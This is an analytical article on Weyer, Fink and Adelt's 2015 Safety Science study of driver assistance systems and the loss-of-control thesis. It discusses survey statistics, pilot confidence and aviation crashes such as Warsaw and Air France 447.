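# Weyer, Fink and Adelt's study of smart cars and the loss-of-control thesis

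## The loss-of-control thesis and the Dortmund group's work before the survey

*Human–machine cooperation in smart cars* is a 2015 paper in the journal Safety Science by Johannes Weyer, Robin Fink and Fabian Adelt, three sociologists at TU Dortmund, a German technical university. It concerns driver assistance systems, which warn a driver or take over part of the driving, such as braking, keeping distance or parking. The researchers surveyed 118 drivers in 2010 to test the idea that these systems make drivers feel they have lost control of the car, and found no support for it.

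Weyer became professor of the sociology of technology at Dortmund in 2002 and studies how people work with highly automated transport, in cockpits and cars. Fink and Weyer developed a sociological model of people and machines acting together, and a driving simulator to accompany it. Adelt worked in the same group on computer simulations of transport.

The idea they tested, the loss-of-control thesis, is older than the smart car. It holds that growing automation makes technical systems so complex and opaque that their human operators lose control of them. Weyer (2017), in *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit*, a report on digital technology and public safety, gives the reasoning behind it, which runs in four steps:

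1. Automation adds complexity, because technical systems take over many processes that people used to run.
2. Complexity reduces transparency. Operators lose direct contact with the process and depend on the picture of it on their screens, while computers make decisions at high speed.
3. The operator falls out of the loop. With incomplete information and unclear options, he or she no longer follows what the system is doing and cannot step in effectively.
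4. Control is then missing at the moment when something fails and the person has to take over.

Any of these steps can fail. A complex machine may be easy to understand if its designers planned the display carefully, and an operator with poor information may still have a switch that stops the machine.

Weyer's wording also moves between two conclusions. He asks whether the spread of autonomous technology necessarily produces a *feeling* of lost control, but the reason he gives is that complexity may outgrow people's *ability* to control. Perceived control is how much control drivers report feeling they have over the car, while actual control is what they can notice, prevent or correct while a system is operating. A driver can have plenty of perceived control and very little actual control.

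### From the cockpit to the car

The best evidence for the thesis comes from aviation, where Weyer began. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with "fly-by-wire" steering. In older aircraft, a hydraulic system carried the pilot's commands straight to the engines and control surfaces. In the A320, the commands go first to an on-board computer, which checks them, calculates the appropriate values and keeps them within preset limits. The computer also processes the readings that pilots see. Weyer grants that this made flying safer and more comfortable.

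It also changed the job. Pilots told Weyer's group in interviews that they saw themselves less as fliers than as managers of a complex system who mainly checked that everything worked. Their powers shrank, yet the airline still expected them to find a solution quickly in an emergency, using skills they had little chance to practise because normal flights no longer required them.

Two A320 crashes show how this can go wrong. In *Vermenschlichung der Technik*, Weyer (2022) recounts how the automation crashed one aircraft on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992 without the pilots realising what was happening. In the fatal landing of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw in September 1993, the crew knew what they wanted to do, but an automatic safety mechanism stopped them from slowing the aircraft in the usual way. Airbus had designed the mechanism to keep the brakes from activating under certain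 conditions and had not foreseen the circumstances of that landing.

In his 2017 report, Weyer names two sources for the feeling of lost control. The operator either no longer has the usual means of intervening, as in Warsaw, or no longer understands the system well enough to use the means that remain, as in Strasbourg. A common form of the second problem is "mode confusion", in which pilots do not know which operating mode the system is in. The aircraft makes some mode changes automatically, for instance switching from flight mode to ground mode after touching the runway.

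None of this makes the loss of control inevitable, and one of Weyer's own cases counts against it. During a storm in March 2008, an A320 came close to disaster on its approach to Hamburg. By then pilots were allowed to switch off the autopilot briefly and fly by hand, and they saved the aircraft. Weyer describes the intervening years as a learning process in which Airbus and the rest of the industry backed away from their most ambitious automation. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 also complicate the simple version of the thesis. Faulty input signals led MCAS, a system that adjusts the aircraft's trim in the background, to push the aircraft into unstable positions and counteract the pilots' corrections. But Boeing had not told pilots that the system was on board, how it worked or how to turn it off. This lack of information made the system opaque to pilots at least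 as much as its complexity did. The aviation record therefore supports a narrower claim than the thesis, namely that operators lose control through particular decisions about design and training, and can regain it through others.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to cars. In *Creating order in hybrid systems*, Weyer and Reineke (2005) saw engineers transferring the "intelligent plane" concept to the road, with "steer-by-wire" technology and cars that exchange data over a network. They warned that the computerised cockpit had worked only after the industry redefined the roles of pilot and autopilot and settled who was responsible for what. Pilots had to learn new rules of coordination, some of them only through experience, and car buyers get no comparable training.

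Road and air traffic also differ. Aircraft follow fixed routes at safe distances, monitored by controllers, whereas cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians pass much closer to one another than aviation would allow. However, a car that cannot handle a situation can pull over and switch on its hazard lights, while an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Operators therefore face more surprises on the road but have the option of stopping, and it is hard to say in advance which difference matters more.

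### Too much trust and too little

Operators can also lose control even when no mechanism blocks them. When they trust the system too much ("overtrust"), they neglect to monitor it. They then notice a critical state too late, which specialists call an "automation surprise", or accept a wrong instruction without checking it. Weyer, following the psychologist Dietrich Manzey, points out the irony that as a system becomes more reliable, careless monitoring has consequences less often, so careless operators seldom find out what they are risking.

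Undertrust is the opposite error. People underestimate how reliable the automation is, often after a malfunction they could not explain, and stop using it. This is especially common with warning systems. A device that warns pilots when the aircraft comes dangerously close to the ground has to be very sensitive, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm. A crew that does not understand why may switch off a device that could save their lives. Manzey's remedy is to make automation reliable, useful and comprehensible, so that people can trust it appropriately.

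Weyer defines trust in automation as the willingness to give up control temporarily and rely on another person or a device to do the task reliably. By this definition, a driver who lets the car keep its own distance has handed over some control on purpose. Drivers constantly do this when they press the accelerator and trust that the engine works, relying on third parties such as the TÜV, Germany's vehicle inspectors, to have checked it. Delegation alone doesn't support the loss-of-control thesis, which requires that drivers lose control without having agreed to it or be unable to take it back when it matters. Survey respondents who are happy to delegate braking therefore trust the car, but whether that trust is deserved remains an open question.

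### The car as a hybrid system

The Dortmund group started from the view that people and machines can produce an outcome together. Much of the older debate about automation assumed that either the person or the machine is in charge, so that whatever one gains the other must lose. In the 2022 paper Weyer illustrates the group's view with a telephone call, which neither the caller nor the telephone makes alone. Sociologists of technology call such an arrangement a hybrid system, whose behaviour results from what both the person and the machine do. A car with assistance systems is another example. If the brake assistant sounds a warning, the driver ignores it and the car carries on at the same speed, that speed is a joint product, and an outside observer would have trouble separating the driver's contribution from the car's.

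The group describes the machine's share in terms of the agency that people attribute to it. Agency here means the capacity to accomplish something practical, such as opening a door when an authorised person approaches, or to change what a person does, such as leading a driver to drop a plan to turn left at the next junction. The term does not imply an inner life. Weyer accepts that these systems are deterministic in the technical sense and operate only within the limits of their programming. A brake assistant looks as if it "wants" to avoid an accident and "decides" to brake hard before the driver does, and Weyer regards arguing over the quotation marks as hair-splitting. Sociologists are interested in the observable fact that people treat the device this way. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had already argued in 1996 that people show the same kinds of social reaction to computers as they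 do to one another.

Ergonomists held a similar view at about the same time. Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009), in *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, described the driver and the automation as separate agents that pursue their own goals while contributing to a common task. The two may usefully check each other, or they may conflict. On this view, many of the psychological problems of in-car automation come from poor communication between human and machine. Unlike the loss-of-control thesis, this diagnosis suggests that engineers might solve these problems by improving communication, without reducing automation.

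The Dortmund version included a formal model, which Fink and Weyer adapted from the German sociologist Hartmut Esser. Esser had explained large social patterns by tracing them back to the choices of individual people, and Fink and Weyer extended his scheme to machines. In their model, every participant in a hybrid system, human or technical, has a set of possible actions and picks the one with the greatest subjective utility, given its preferences and its perception of the situation. For a brake assistant in a dangerous situation, that action is braking. These choices combine to produce the car's behaviour, and the behaviour of many cars produces traffic, including traffic jams. The state of the traffic then sets the conditions for the next round of choices.

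### The SimHybS experiments

The model became the software SimHybS ("Simulation of Hybrid Systems"). *Attributionsprozesse in hybriden Systemen* (Fink 2009), a Dortmund working paper, dealt with the experimental side. Two articles followed in April 2011. Fink and Weyer wrote *Autonome Technik als Herausforderung der soziologischen Handlungstheorie* (Fink and Weyer 2011) for theorists of social action and *Die Interaktion von Mensch und autonomer Technik in soziologischer Perspektive* (Weyer and Fink 2011) for the technology-assessment journal TATuP.

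In the experiments a participant sat in front of a screen that showed a simple traffic scene and steered a car together with an assistance system. Other, "dumb" vehicles got in the way. The researchers told participants to pursue three goals that partly conflict: complete laps, keep to the speed limits and avoid accidents. Each person did seven runs of about two minutes, and the researchers varied who did what:

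| Mode | What the assistance system did |
|---|---|
| Lateral control | Steered the car |
| Longitudinal control | Increased and reduced the speed |
| Manual | Only gave warnings |
| Automatic | Carried out all actions |

After each run the researchers questioned the participant. They could then compare what the participant believed with the logs of everything the assistance system had done and with the role they had programmed it to play. A road test or an ordinary questionnaire seldom brings all three together.

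The first finding, on agency, was that participants gave a set of actions the same value whether they or the assistance system was in charge of them. Weyer takes this as strong evidence that people see the machine as an equal partner, at least within the experiment. But someone who rates steering as equally important whoever does it may only be expressing a view about steering, not about the machine.

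The second finding surprised the group, and it matters more for safety. After each run the researchers asked which goals the assistance system had pursued, and the answers varied widely. A large share of the participants (Weyer gives no percentage) had assumed that dividing the actions also meant dividing the goals. They thought, for example, that if the system controlled the speed, it could also take care of the speed limits. They therefore gave up goals for which they were still responsible.

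In a real car, a driver may believe that the car is monitoring for a hazard it was not designed to detect, so nobody is watching for it. This differs from ordinary overtrust, in which a driver thinks that the system does its job better than it does. These participants were wrong about what the job was, and a more reliable system would not have corrected them. Complexity did not cause the mistake either, since the simulated car was very simple. According to the loss-of-control thesis, the danger comes from opaque machinery, but a comparable danger appeared here with almost none. Participants had only seven two-minute runs to learn what the system did, however, so the experiments cannot show whether a driver with months of practice would form a more accurate picture or settle into the wrong one.

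### Complexity on the floor and in the head

Weyer took the terms for this problem from a 1990 text by the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Weick used "technology on the floor" for the objective complexity of a system, meaning structural features, such as non-linear interactions, that make its behaviour hard to understand or predict. "Technology in the head" refers to operators' mental models of what is happening inside the system, which can differ considerably from what actually happens.

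The distinction weakens the thesis at its second step. If complexity depends partly on the operator's perception, one operator may find a system baffling because of overload, stress, or gaps in knowledge and training, while another manages the same system well. The remedy would then be better training, more practice, and less time and cost pressure, rather than simpler machines. Reasoning about machines alone cannot establish how often operators feel lost, so the group asked drivers and, later, airline pilots.

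Weyer acknowledges that surveys reach many people but record only attitudes and perceptions, whereas direct observation and simulators come closer to behaviour. Surveys are even weaker when respondents have never used the technology. In a 2015 European Union survey of attitudes to robots, only 14 percent of respondents had any experience with one, and Weyer suspected that many of the rest were just voicing their fears. Drivers in 2010 were better placed to answer, because many kinds of assistance systems were by then spreading quickly through new cars.

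## The 2010 survey of drivers and what it found

The Dortmund group surveyed 118 drivers to test whether automation makes people feel that they are losing control. If it does, drivers whose cars have many assistance systems should feel less in control than drivers whose cars have few.

Weyer gives the main figures in his 2017 report, which he compiled from earlier texts, many of them co-written. He does not say there how the group recruited the drivers or worded the questionnaire, or which questions made up its measure of perceived control. Recruitment matters because people who agree to answer questions about car technology may like it more than most drivers do. The wording could also affect the results, since drivers may answer a question about feeling in control differently from one about being able to stop the car if a system fails.

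### The equipment

The cars had six assistance systems on average. Most had ABS, which stops the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, and ESP, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. Navigation devices, built in or portable, were also common. For the other systems Weyer gives percentages:

| System | What it does | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Holds a set speed | 64.3% |
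| Rain sensor | Switches on the wipers | 62.9% |
| Parking assistant | Helps the driver park | 48.6% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a set speed and keeps distance from the car ahead | 18.3% |
| Lane-keeping assistant | Helps keep the car in its lane | 9.6% |

These systems vary widely, and few of the drivers had the ones most relevant to the loss-of-control thesis. The thesis is about machines that take over a continuing task and make decisions that the operator has to follow. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping fit that description best. A rain sensor does not take the driver out of the loop, and ABS acts for a moment in an emergency and needs no supervision. If the percentages refer to the whole sample, about 22 people had adaptive cruise control and about 11 had a lane-keeping assistant, and some probably had both.

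The number of systems is a crude measure of complexity. A car with ABS, ESP, a navigation device, a rain sensor, ordinary cruise control and a parking assistant has the average of six systems, but nothing in it resembles an A320 cockpit.

### More systems, more perceived control

The survey did not support the hypothesis that drivers feel less in control as the number of assistance systems rises. Weyer reports that drivers with more systems on board tended to feel more in control. He shows this in a chart for what he calls guidance systems, in which driver and machine interact intensively, but he gives no coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unknown. His only example of a guidance system is adaptive cruise control. The chart covers most of the sample if the category also includes ordinary cruise control, but otherwise it may depend on a couple of dozen people.

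One explanation for the result is that the systems work. ABS lets a driver keep steering during an emergency stop, when locked wheels would send the car straight ahead. The computer operates the brakes, but the driver has more influence over where the car goes. A driver who has noticed this has good reason to feel more in control, and the example fits the group's view that a machine can take on more control without leaving the person with less.

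But the drivers also chose their cars, and many assistance systems were optional extras in 2010. People who like technology are more likely to pay for such extras, and in this survey they also felt more in control (the correlation was 0.326). If liking technology had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of systems in the car, the number of systems would have a correlation of about 0.16 with perceived control even if the systems had no effect on it. Drivers with more systems would still report more control even if the systems slightly reduced it. The 0.5 is illustrative, since Weyer's account does not include the real figure or an analysis that holds attitude constant.

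Selection also works in the other direction. A driver who tried adaptive cruise control in a friend's car and hated it would probably not buy it, and would then appear in the survey as someone with few systems. Such choices could hide a modest loss of perceived control, but are less likely to hide a large one. The survey is therefore fair evidence that assistance systems were not making drivers in general feel helpless in 2010, but much weaker evidence that the systems made them feel more in control.

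Even that negative finding is uncertain for the advanced systems. A comparison between the 22 owners of adaptive cruise control and the other 96 drivers would have a margin of error of almost half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If owners felt noticeably less in control than the other drivers, a survey of this size might well miss it.

### Malfunctions and attitudes

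The researchers also asked about bad experiences, with "automation surprises" in mind. They had not expected that only 15.5 percent of respondents would report occasional or frequent malfunctions, which is about 18 people if everyone answered. These drivers tended to feel less in control. The correlation between malfunctions and perceived control was −0.314, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

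Respondents' general attitude to technology correlated with perceived control at 0.326. Weyer sorted the respondents into four groups by attitude, and the group that liked technology most felt much more in control than the group that liked it least. He concludes from this that a sense of lost control comes mainly from factors unrelated to the particular system. He writes that attitude seems to play a much larger role than negative experience.

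The two correlations do not support that ranking. They differ in size by only 0.012. With about 118 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the size of each runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.47, so a second survey could easily reverse their order. Each factor accounts for about a tenth of the variation in perceived control, so even if the two did not overlap, some 80 percent would have other sources.

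Weyer discounts malfunctions because, he says, the correlation mainly reflects the small group of drivers who had bad experiences and very low perceived control. That is a sensible point about how common the problem was. Most drivers reported no such trouble, so malfunctions cannot explain differences in perceived control among them, whereas attitudes to technology could, since everybody has some attitude to it.

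Malfunctions can still have a strong effect on the drivers who experience them. When only a few people in a sample have had an experience, it must make a large difference to them to produce a correlation of 0.3 across the whole sample. If the researchers had simply divided the drivers into the 15.5 percent who reported malfunctions and everyone else, a correlation of −0.314 would mean that the average driver in the small group was nearly 0.9 standard deviations below the others in perceived control. For attitude, a correlation of 0.326 implies a gap of a little over 0.8 standard deviations between the quarter of drivers who like technology most and the quarter who like it least, if the answers follow a normal distribution. By this rough calculation, malfunctions go with about as large a drop in perceived control as moving from the most enthusiastic quarter to the least.

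The last step of the thesis concerns the moment when a system fails, so the survey's evidence on it comes mainly from drivers who had experienced a failure. These drivers reported what the thesis would lead us to expect. This is the survey result most favourable to the thesis, but it concerns only about 18 people.

Neither correlation shows what caused what. A driver who dislikes technology may be quicker to call a puzzling but correct action a malfunction, and feeling in control of the car may lead a driver to like technology. Asking about malfunctions could also miss many automation surprises, because a driver may be badly surprised when the car correctly follows a rule he or she does not know about, yet have no malfunction to report. The braking mechanism in the Warsaw crash, for example, was working as designed.

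### Who steers, who brakes, who parks

The group also asked respondents to divide steering, braking and parking between the driver and the assistance systems, in steps of 25 percent from all human to all machine. Respondents answered once for the car of the present and once for the car of 2020. The percentages match 104 to 106 respondents per question, so about a dozen of the 118 did not answer each one.

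The table shows what percentage of respondents chose each division. The last column is the machine's average share, calculated from the answers.

| Task and car | Machine 0% | Machine 25% | Machine 50% | Machine 75% | Machine 100% | Average machine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, 2010 | 64.8 | 32.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.8% |
| Braking, 2010 | 37.1 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 20.3% |
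| Parking, 2010 | 65.4 | 28.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 10.5% |
| **All three, 2010** | 55.8 | 36.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | **13.5%** |
| Steering, 2020 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 28.1% |
| Braking, 2020 | 12.3 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 21.7 | 0.9 | 41.0% |
| Parking, 2020 | 12.3 | 21.7 | 28.3 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 51.0% |
| **All three, 2020** | 17.9 | 32.4 | 25.8 | 19.5 | 4.4 | **40.0%** |

To get the average share, multiply each machine share by the proportion of people who chose it and add up the results. For all three tasks in 2010:

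(0.369 × 25) + (0.051 × 50) + (0.019 × 75) + (0.003 × 100) = 13.5

The same calculation for 2020 gives 40.0. These averages are approximate, because someone who thought the machine did a tenth of the braking had to answer either 0 or 25 percent.

Respondents expected the machine's share to triple in ten years. The expected rise was steepest for parking, from about a tenth to about half. It was smallest for steering, and nobody expected the machine to do all of the steering. Weyer takes this to mean that steering is the activity people least like to delegate to technology. However, steering stands out only in the forecast. In the 2010 figures, steering and parking are almost level, and braking is the exception.

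Weyer mislabels one category when he discusses the forecast. He writes the human share first and says that the categories 75/25 and 0/100 together rise from 2.2 to 23.9 percent, but those totals are for 25/75 and 0/100, in which the machine does three quarters or all of the work (1.9 + 0.3 and 19.5 + 4.4). The categories as printed would total 36.8 percent for 2020 and would include people who expected the driver to keep most of the task.

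The German wording may also have affected the answers on steering. Weyer's text calls the task *Lenken*, which means turning the wheel, but the question in his table is "Wer steuert das Auto?" The verb *steuern* can mean steering a car or controlling it more generally. In 2010, about 35 percent of respondents gave the machine some share of this task, although fewer than 10 percent had a lane-keeping assistant. Some of them may have been thinking of cruise control, ESP or the navigation device. If the questionnaire used the same wording as the table, the answers may show how people felt about handing over control of the car as a whole.

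### From expecting automation to trusting it

Weyer concludes that automation makes systems more complex, but that the interplay of people and autonomous technology does not necessarily lead to a loss of control. He says that the thesis could not be confirmed and that most respondents could imagine giving up some control in future cars. The chapter also covers the group's survey of airline pilots, and it ends with his summary of the Dortmund studies as evidence that trust in autonomous technology is quite high.

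As Weyer describes it, the survey measured how much control drivers felt they had and how they thought people and machines would divide the work. Drivers' trust, meaning their willingness to hand over control for a time, has to be inferred from these answers. High perceived control is compatible with both high and low trust. A driver may feel in control because he or she does not trust the adaptive cruise control and keeps a foot over the brake. Another may trust it completely and therefore no longer feel in charge of the car's speed.

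The forecast for 2020 is no better as a measure of acceptance, because people can predict that cars will brake for themselves and still dread it. Acceptance would mean being willing to use the technology or to hand over the task. Weyer variously describes the same answers as what people expect, what they can imagine and what they are reluctant to hand over.

The answers may also reflect what was on sale in 2010. Nearly half the drivers had a parking assistant, 18.3 percent had adaptive cruise control, which can brake, and 9.6 percent had lane keeping. They expected the machine's share in 2020 to be largest in parking, smaller in braking and smallest in steering. They may have looked at the cars around them and assumed that the most widespread automation would advance furthest, or they may have been most attached to steering. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

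Researchers can ask about trust directly. In FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), a multi-country survey for a group of motoring organisations, drivers gave adaptive cruise control a mean score of 3.76 for trust and 4.04 for satisfaction. In answer to a separate question, 69 percent said they used it frequently or all the time. With separate questions, researchers can identify drivers who are satisfied with a system and use it often but do not fully trust it, which they cannot do with the 2010 figures.

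The survey answers give some support to a more modest claim about acceptance. On average, 82 percent of respondents expected the machine to do at least part of each task in 2020, and nothing in Weyer's account suggests they found the idea outlandish. But 32 percent expected it to do only a quarter, which Weyer classes as assisted driving, and fewer than one in four expected it to do most of the work. Drivers who expect help with braking have not agreed to an arrangement in which they might lose control of the car, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would react to one.

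The survey also cannot show how much control the drivers actually had. Their answers did not always match their equipment. 48.6 percent had a parking assistant, but only about 35 percent said that the machine did any of the parking, perhaps because some of these devices only beep when the car gets close to an obstacle. Unlike in the SimHybS experiments, the group had no log to check the drivers' beliefs against. That is a serious limitation for a test of this thesis, because a driver who has fallen out of the loop without noticing will report feeling in control.

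## How the result fits Weyer's later work on automation

Few of the drivers in the 2010 survey had much automation in their cars that they could lose control to. Airline pilots work with a great deal of it, and the Dortmund group had surveyed them two years earlier, although the results came out later. The working paper *Can pilots still fly?* appeared in 2015. *Confidence in hybrid collaboration* (Weyer, 2016) then presented the survey in Safety Science, which had also published the drivers' study.

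The group interviewed pilots in 2007 and put a questionnaire online in summer 2008, with help from a pilot-training network and the pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit. They received 278 responses, 199 of them usable. On average, the respondents were 40 years old and had 7,254 hours of flying experience. More than three quarters worked for Lufthansa or Eurowings, so the results mainly describe pilots at two German airlines. Regional jets were the most common aircraft (39.0 percent), followed by Boeings (29.2) and Airbuses (26.7). The data do not separate older jets exactly from the computerised generation, so some respondents may have worked with less automation than others.

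### What went with confidence

Weyer wanted to explain "confidence in hybrid collaboration", meaning confidence in flying as a joint effort of pilot and machine. He measured it by how strongly pilots agreed with six statements, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.37, well above the midpoint of 3.5. He classed 56.0 percent of the pilots as having high confidence and another 32.1 percent as having very high confidence.

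He then ran a regression on data from 185 pilots to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with confidence when the others stayed constant. The model accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in their confidence scores (adjusted R² 0.312).

| Factor | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving a change of roles between pilot and machine | 0.372 | Yes (1% level) |
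| Seeing the machine as an equal partner | 0.232 | Yes (1% level) |
| Flying long-haul | −0.160 | Yes (5% level) |
| Age | 0.096 | No |
| Flying a Boeing | −0.095 | No |
| Claiming final authority for the human | −0.082 | No |
| Perceiving the aircraft as complex | −0.029 | No |

A coefficient of 0.372 means that, other things being equal, pilots who were one standard deviation higher on perceived role change were 0.372 standard deviations higher on confidence.

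The last row surprised Weyer most. He had expected pilots who found their aircraft complex to have less confidence, but found practically no link. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for that coefficient runs from −0.16 to 0.10, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. On its face, this is better evidence against the loss-of-control thesis than anything in the drivers' survey, because the thesis starts from complexity and the group asked pilots about it directly.

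Nearly all the pilots also wanted the human always to have the last word, with average agreement of 5.75 out of 6. Weyer had expected pilots with this view to have less confidence in working with the machine, but pilots who discussed the results with the group saw no conflict. They claimed the right to decide, and gave it up for a time to work with the automatic systems as equals. This matches his definition of trust as giving up control temporarily. Such trust also depends on the pilot being able to take control back, which the crew at Warsaw could not do.

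The regression is a poor test of that explanation. When almost everybody agrees with a statement, the answers vary little, so any link with confidence is hard to detect. If 5.75 is the average for a single question, at least three quarters of the pilots must have chosen the top answer. Weyer calls his hypothesis about final authority refuted, but it would be safer to say that this sample could not test it.

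### What the confidence scale measures

The six statements behind the confidence score are, in paraphrase:

- Flying today relies mostly on routines.
- Without the technical support systems, a pilot feels unprotected.
- Pilots monitor the system and take direct control only if something goes wrong.
- Pilots are increasingly becoming system managers.
- Their job is more to program the flight management system than to steer by hand.
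- They are increasingly becoming machine operators.

None of the six statements mentions confidence or trust. A pilot who resents having become a machine operator could agree with all of them, and one who feels unprotected without the systems may depend on them without being confident in them. The statement about monitoring describes the position in which, according to the loss-of-control thesis, operators fall out of the loop. A high score shows that pilots think their job now consists largely of managing automation. The result on complexity then means only that pilots who find their aircraft complex describe their job in much the same way as other pilots, though they may still trust the systems less.

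The scale also overlaps with the strongest predictor, perceived role change. Two of the six statements are about what pilots are "increasingly" becoming, so a pilot who agrees with them is reporting a change of roles. Weyer's 2017 report does not list his four questions on perceived role change, so the exact overlap is unknown, but it probably accounts for part of the 0.372. If answers to those two statements correlated at 0.5 with perceived role change and answers to the other four did not correlate with it at all, the whole scale would still correlate with it at about 0.27, given a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers to the six statements are related) of 0.685. The overlap affects the result for equal partnership less, since none of the six statements is about equality.

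### Experience

Pilots of regional jets had noticeably more confidence than Airbus and Boeing pilots. Weyer thinks this is because regional pilots take off and land more often and so get more practice working with the automation. He concludes from the Dortmund studies that experience with autonomous technology plays an important role.

His direct measure of experience does not support this, because confidence did not correlate with hours flown. Hours may be a poor measure, since much of a long-haul flight is monitoring, but the report gives no count of landings to use instead. Pilots also told the group that the automation in regional jets intervenes less deeply. Regional pilots may therefore have been at ease because they had less automation, which would fit the loss-of-control thesis well.

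Earlier evidence is more favourable to Weyer's view. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline and found that they felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it. The two results need not conflict, because this finding concerns how pilots feel, whereas Weyer's scale mostly measures how they see their job.

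In the Dortmund survey, pilots with more flying hours found their aircraft more complex (a correlation of 0.228). So did older pilots (0.192), although Weyer writes two pages later that age and perceived complexity are unrelated. One of his explanations is that experienced pilots have had more opportunities to see automation fail. If that is right, finding an aircraft complex can be a sign of knowledge, and not just of a lack of understanding that training would fix.

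### Air France 447

The 2017 report treats loss of control as avoidable for both pilots and drivers, given experience, training and good design. Weyer warns that automation driven by what is technically possible can be a dangerous dead end. He prefers human-centred design, in which engineers build on what users know. This takes more effort at the start, but he thinks it produces systems that people accept and whose risks they can manage better.

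In the next chapter he discusses accidents, including one in which a trained crew lost control completely. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. In a tropical storm its speed sensors iced up and gave contradictory readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. Weyer, who relies on the French investigators' final report and a retired Lufthansa pilot, considers this a manageable event. The crew needed to fly straight ahead by hand for about two minutes.

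The pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up and ignored the stall warning until the aircraft was too slow for its wings to carry it. The captain had gone to rest without settling who was in charge or how to cross the storm. According to Weyer, the crew relied blindly on the on-board computer to keep the aircraft within safe limits. But the computer had switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections, and the pilots evidently had not noticed. They had practised stalls only near the ground, never at high altitude or in that mode. Weyer blames poor communication and insufficient training, and rejects early press reports that the automation had made the pilots' task impossible.

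This account is compatible with Weyer's conclusion from the surveys, because he claims only that automation does not *necessarily* lead to a loss of control, and no number of crashes could contradict that. He answers the American sociologist Charles Perrow in the same way. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack between their parts, and Weyer replies that accidents depend on the system's design and the organisation's safety culture.

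Weyer's stronger statement, that the loss-of-control thesis could not be confirmed, fits the crash less well. The pilots missed a change of mode, did not understand what the aircraft was doing and could not fly it when the automation returned control to them, which is most of what the thesis describes. Attributing the crash to poor training does not rule out automation as a cause, since by Weyer's own account automation deprives pilots of practice. Extra training would then make up for that lost practice.

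The appeal to training is also hard to refute. Weyer repeats the complaint that theorists who believe "high-reliability organisations" can run dangerous systems almost without error can respond to any accident by saying that the organisation had let its standards slip. Similarly, someone who believes that well-trained operators keep control can say after any crash that the operators were not trained well enough. To test the claim, researchers would have to define good training beforehand and then see whether crews who had received it coped.

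Lufthansa instructors complain that student pilots waste time trying to "repair" the autopilot when they should switch to manual control and solve the problem calmly afterwards. Weyer expects the same habit in other settings as autonomous vehicles spread. Airlines can correct it in a simulator, but this remedy is less promising for drivers because car buyers don't get simulator training.

### Who controls the traffic

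Weyer places these questions within a larger idea, the "real-time society", in which digital technology lets people plan and act at almost the same time. He developed the idea at book length in *Die Echtzeitgesellschaft* (2019), and a 2021 review of the book was titled *Sorge ohne Fatalismus* ("concern without fatalism"). In the part headed *Auf dem Weg in die Echtzeitgesellschaft*, he describes an older way of working, in which railway planners draw up next week's express connections for trains they will not drive. Drivers also used to plan in advance, with a road atlas, but now they replan on the move.

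The 2017 report explains how this works on the road. Navigation devices and phones constantly send their positions to a company such as TomTom or Google, whose computers work out the state of the traffic and send each driver a forecast and a suggested route. The drivers' choices change the traffic, and the computers adjust their advice. Weyer calls this the central control of decentralised systems. Drivers are free to ignore the advice, but he expects them to follow it more or less blindly because they see only part of the traffic, have little time and have no alternative plan. The group's 2010 questions about steering, braking and parking did not cover this kind of control, in which a driver may do all three unaided and still leave the choice of road to an algorithm that he or she cannot understand.

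Such steering can have large effects even without coercion. The group built a simulator, SimCo, using traffic data from Dortmund and the preferences of 506 survey respondents. Cars had a 62 percent share of travel when the simulated travellers coordinated among themselves, 52 percent when the researchers imposed bans and 37 percent when they offered incentives. These figures depend on how strong the researchers made the incentives and how broad they made the bans, so they do not show that incentives generally work better than bans.

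Central and decentralised control can also contradict each other, as they did on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen on Lake Constance. TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that aircraft use to coordinate with each other, advised the Russian crew to climb, while the air traffic controller told them to descend. Where pilots once had to decide whether another aircraft was on a collision course, this crew had to decide which of two safety systems to obey, and had less than a minute to do so. Weyer traces the confusion to the authorities, who had introduced TCAS alongside the controllers without connecting the two.

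Weyer believes that no state can supervise a company like Google in detail. He proposes that the state instead threaten drastic penalties for the misuse of data and reduce them for companies that can show they had strict internal rules and enforced them. A similar rule might give a navigation company or carmaker a reason to police its own traffic software. But Weyer designed the scheme to protect privacy, and he does not say what would count as misuse when an algorithm directs traffic badly. He also asks whether governments can still control systems that change so fast, but leaves the question largely open.

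### Cars without drivers

In his 2022 paper on the humanising of technology, which grew out of a lecture, Weyer argues that removing the driver shifts the interaction between people and machines to the passengers in the car and the pedestrians and cyclists around it. He supports this with examples and reports no new survey or experiment.

At a zebra crossing, driver and pedestrian usually settle who goes first with a glance and a wave. A driverless car would have to recognise the pedestrian, understand their intentions and predict what will happen next. Weyer expects machines to become better than people at recognising objects, but thinks understanding is much harder. During a Mercedes test drive in 2013, the accompanying driver had to intervene when a pedestrian near a crossing wanted to let the car go first. The car must also communicate with people. Mercedes has proposed projecting a zebra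 crossing onto the road, and Waymo, Google's sister company, designed its driverless cars to tell passengers what they have detected and how they will respond.

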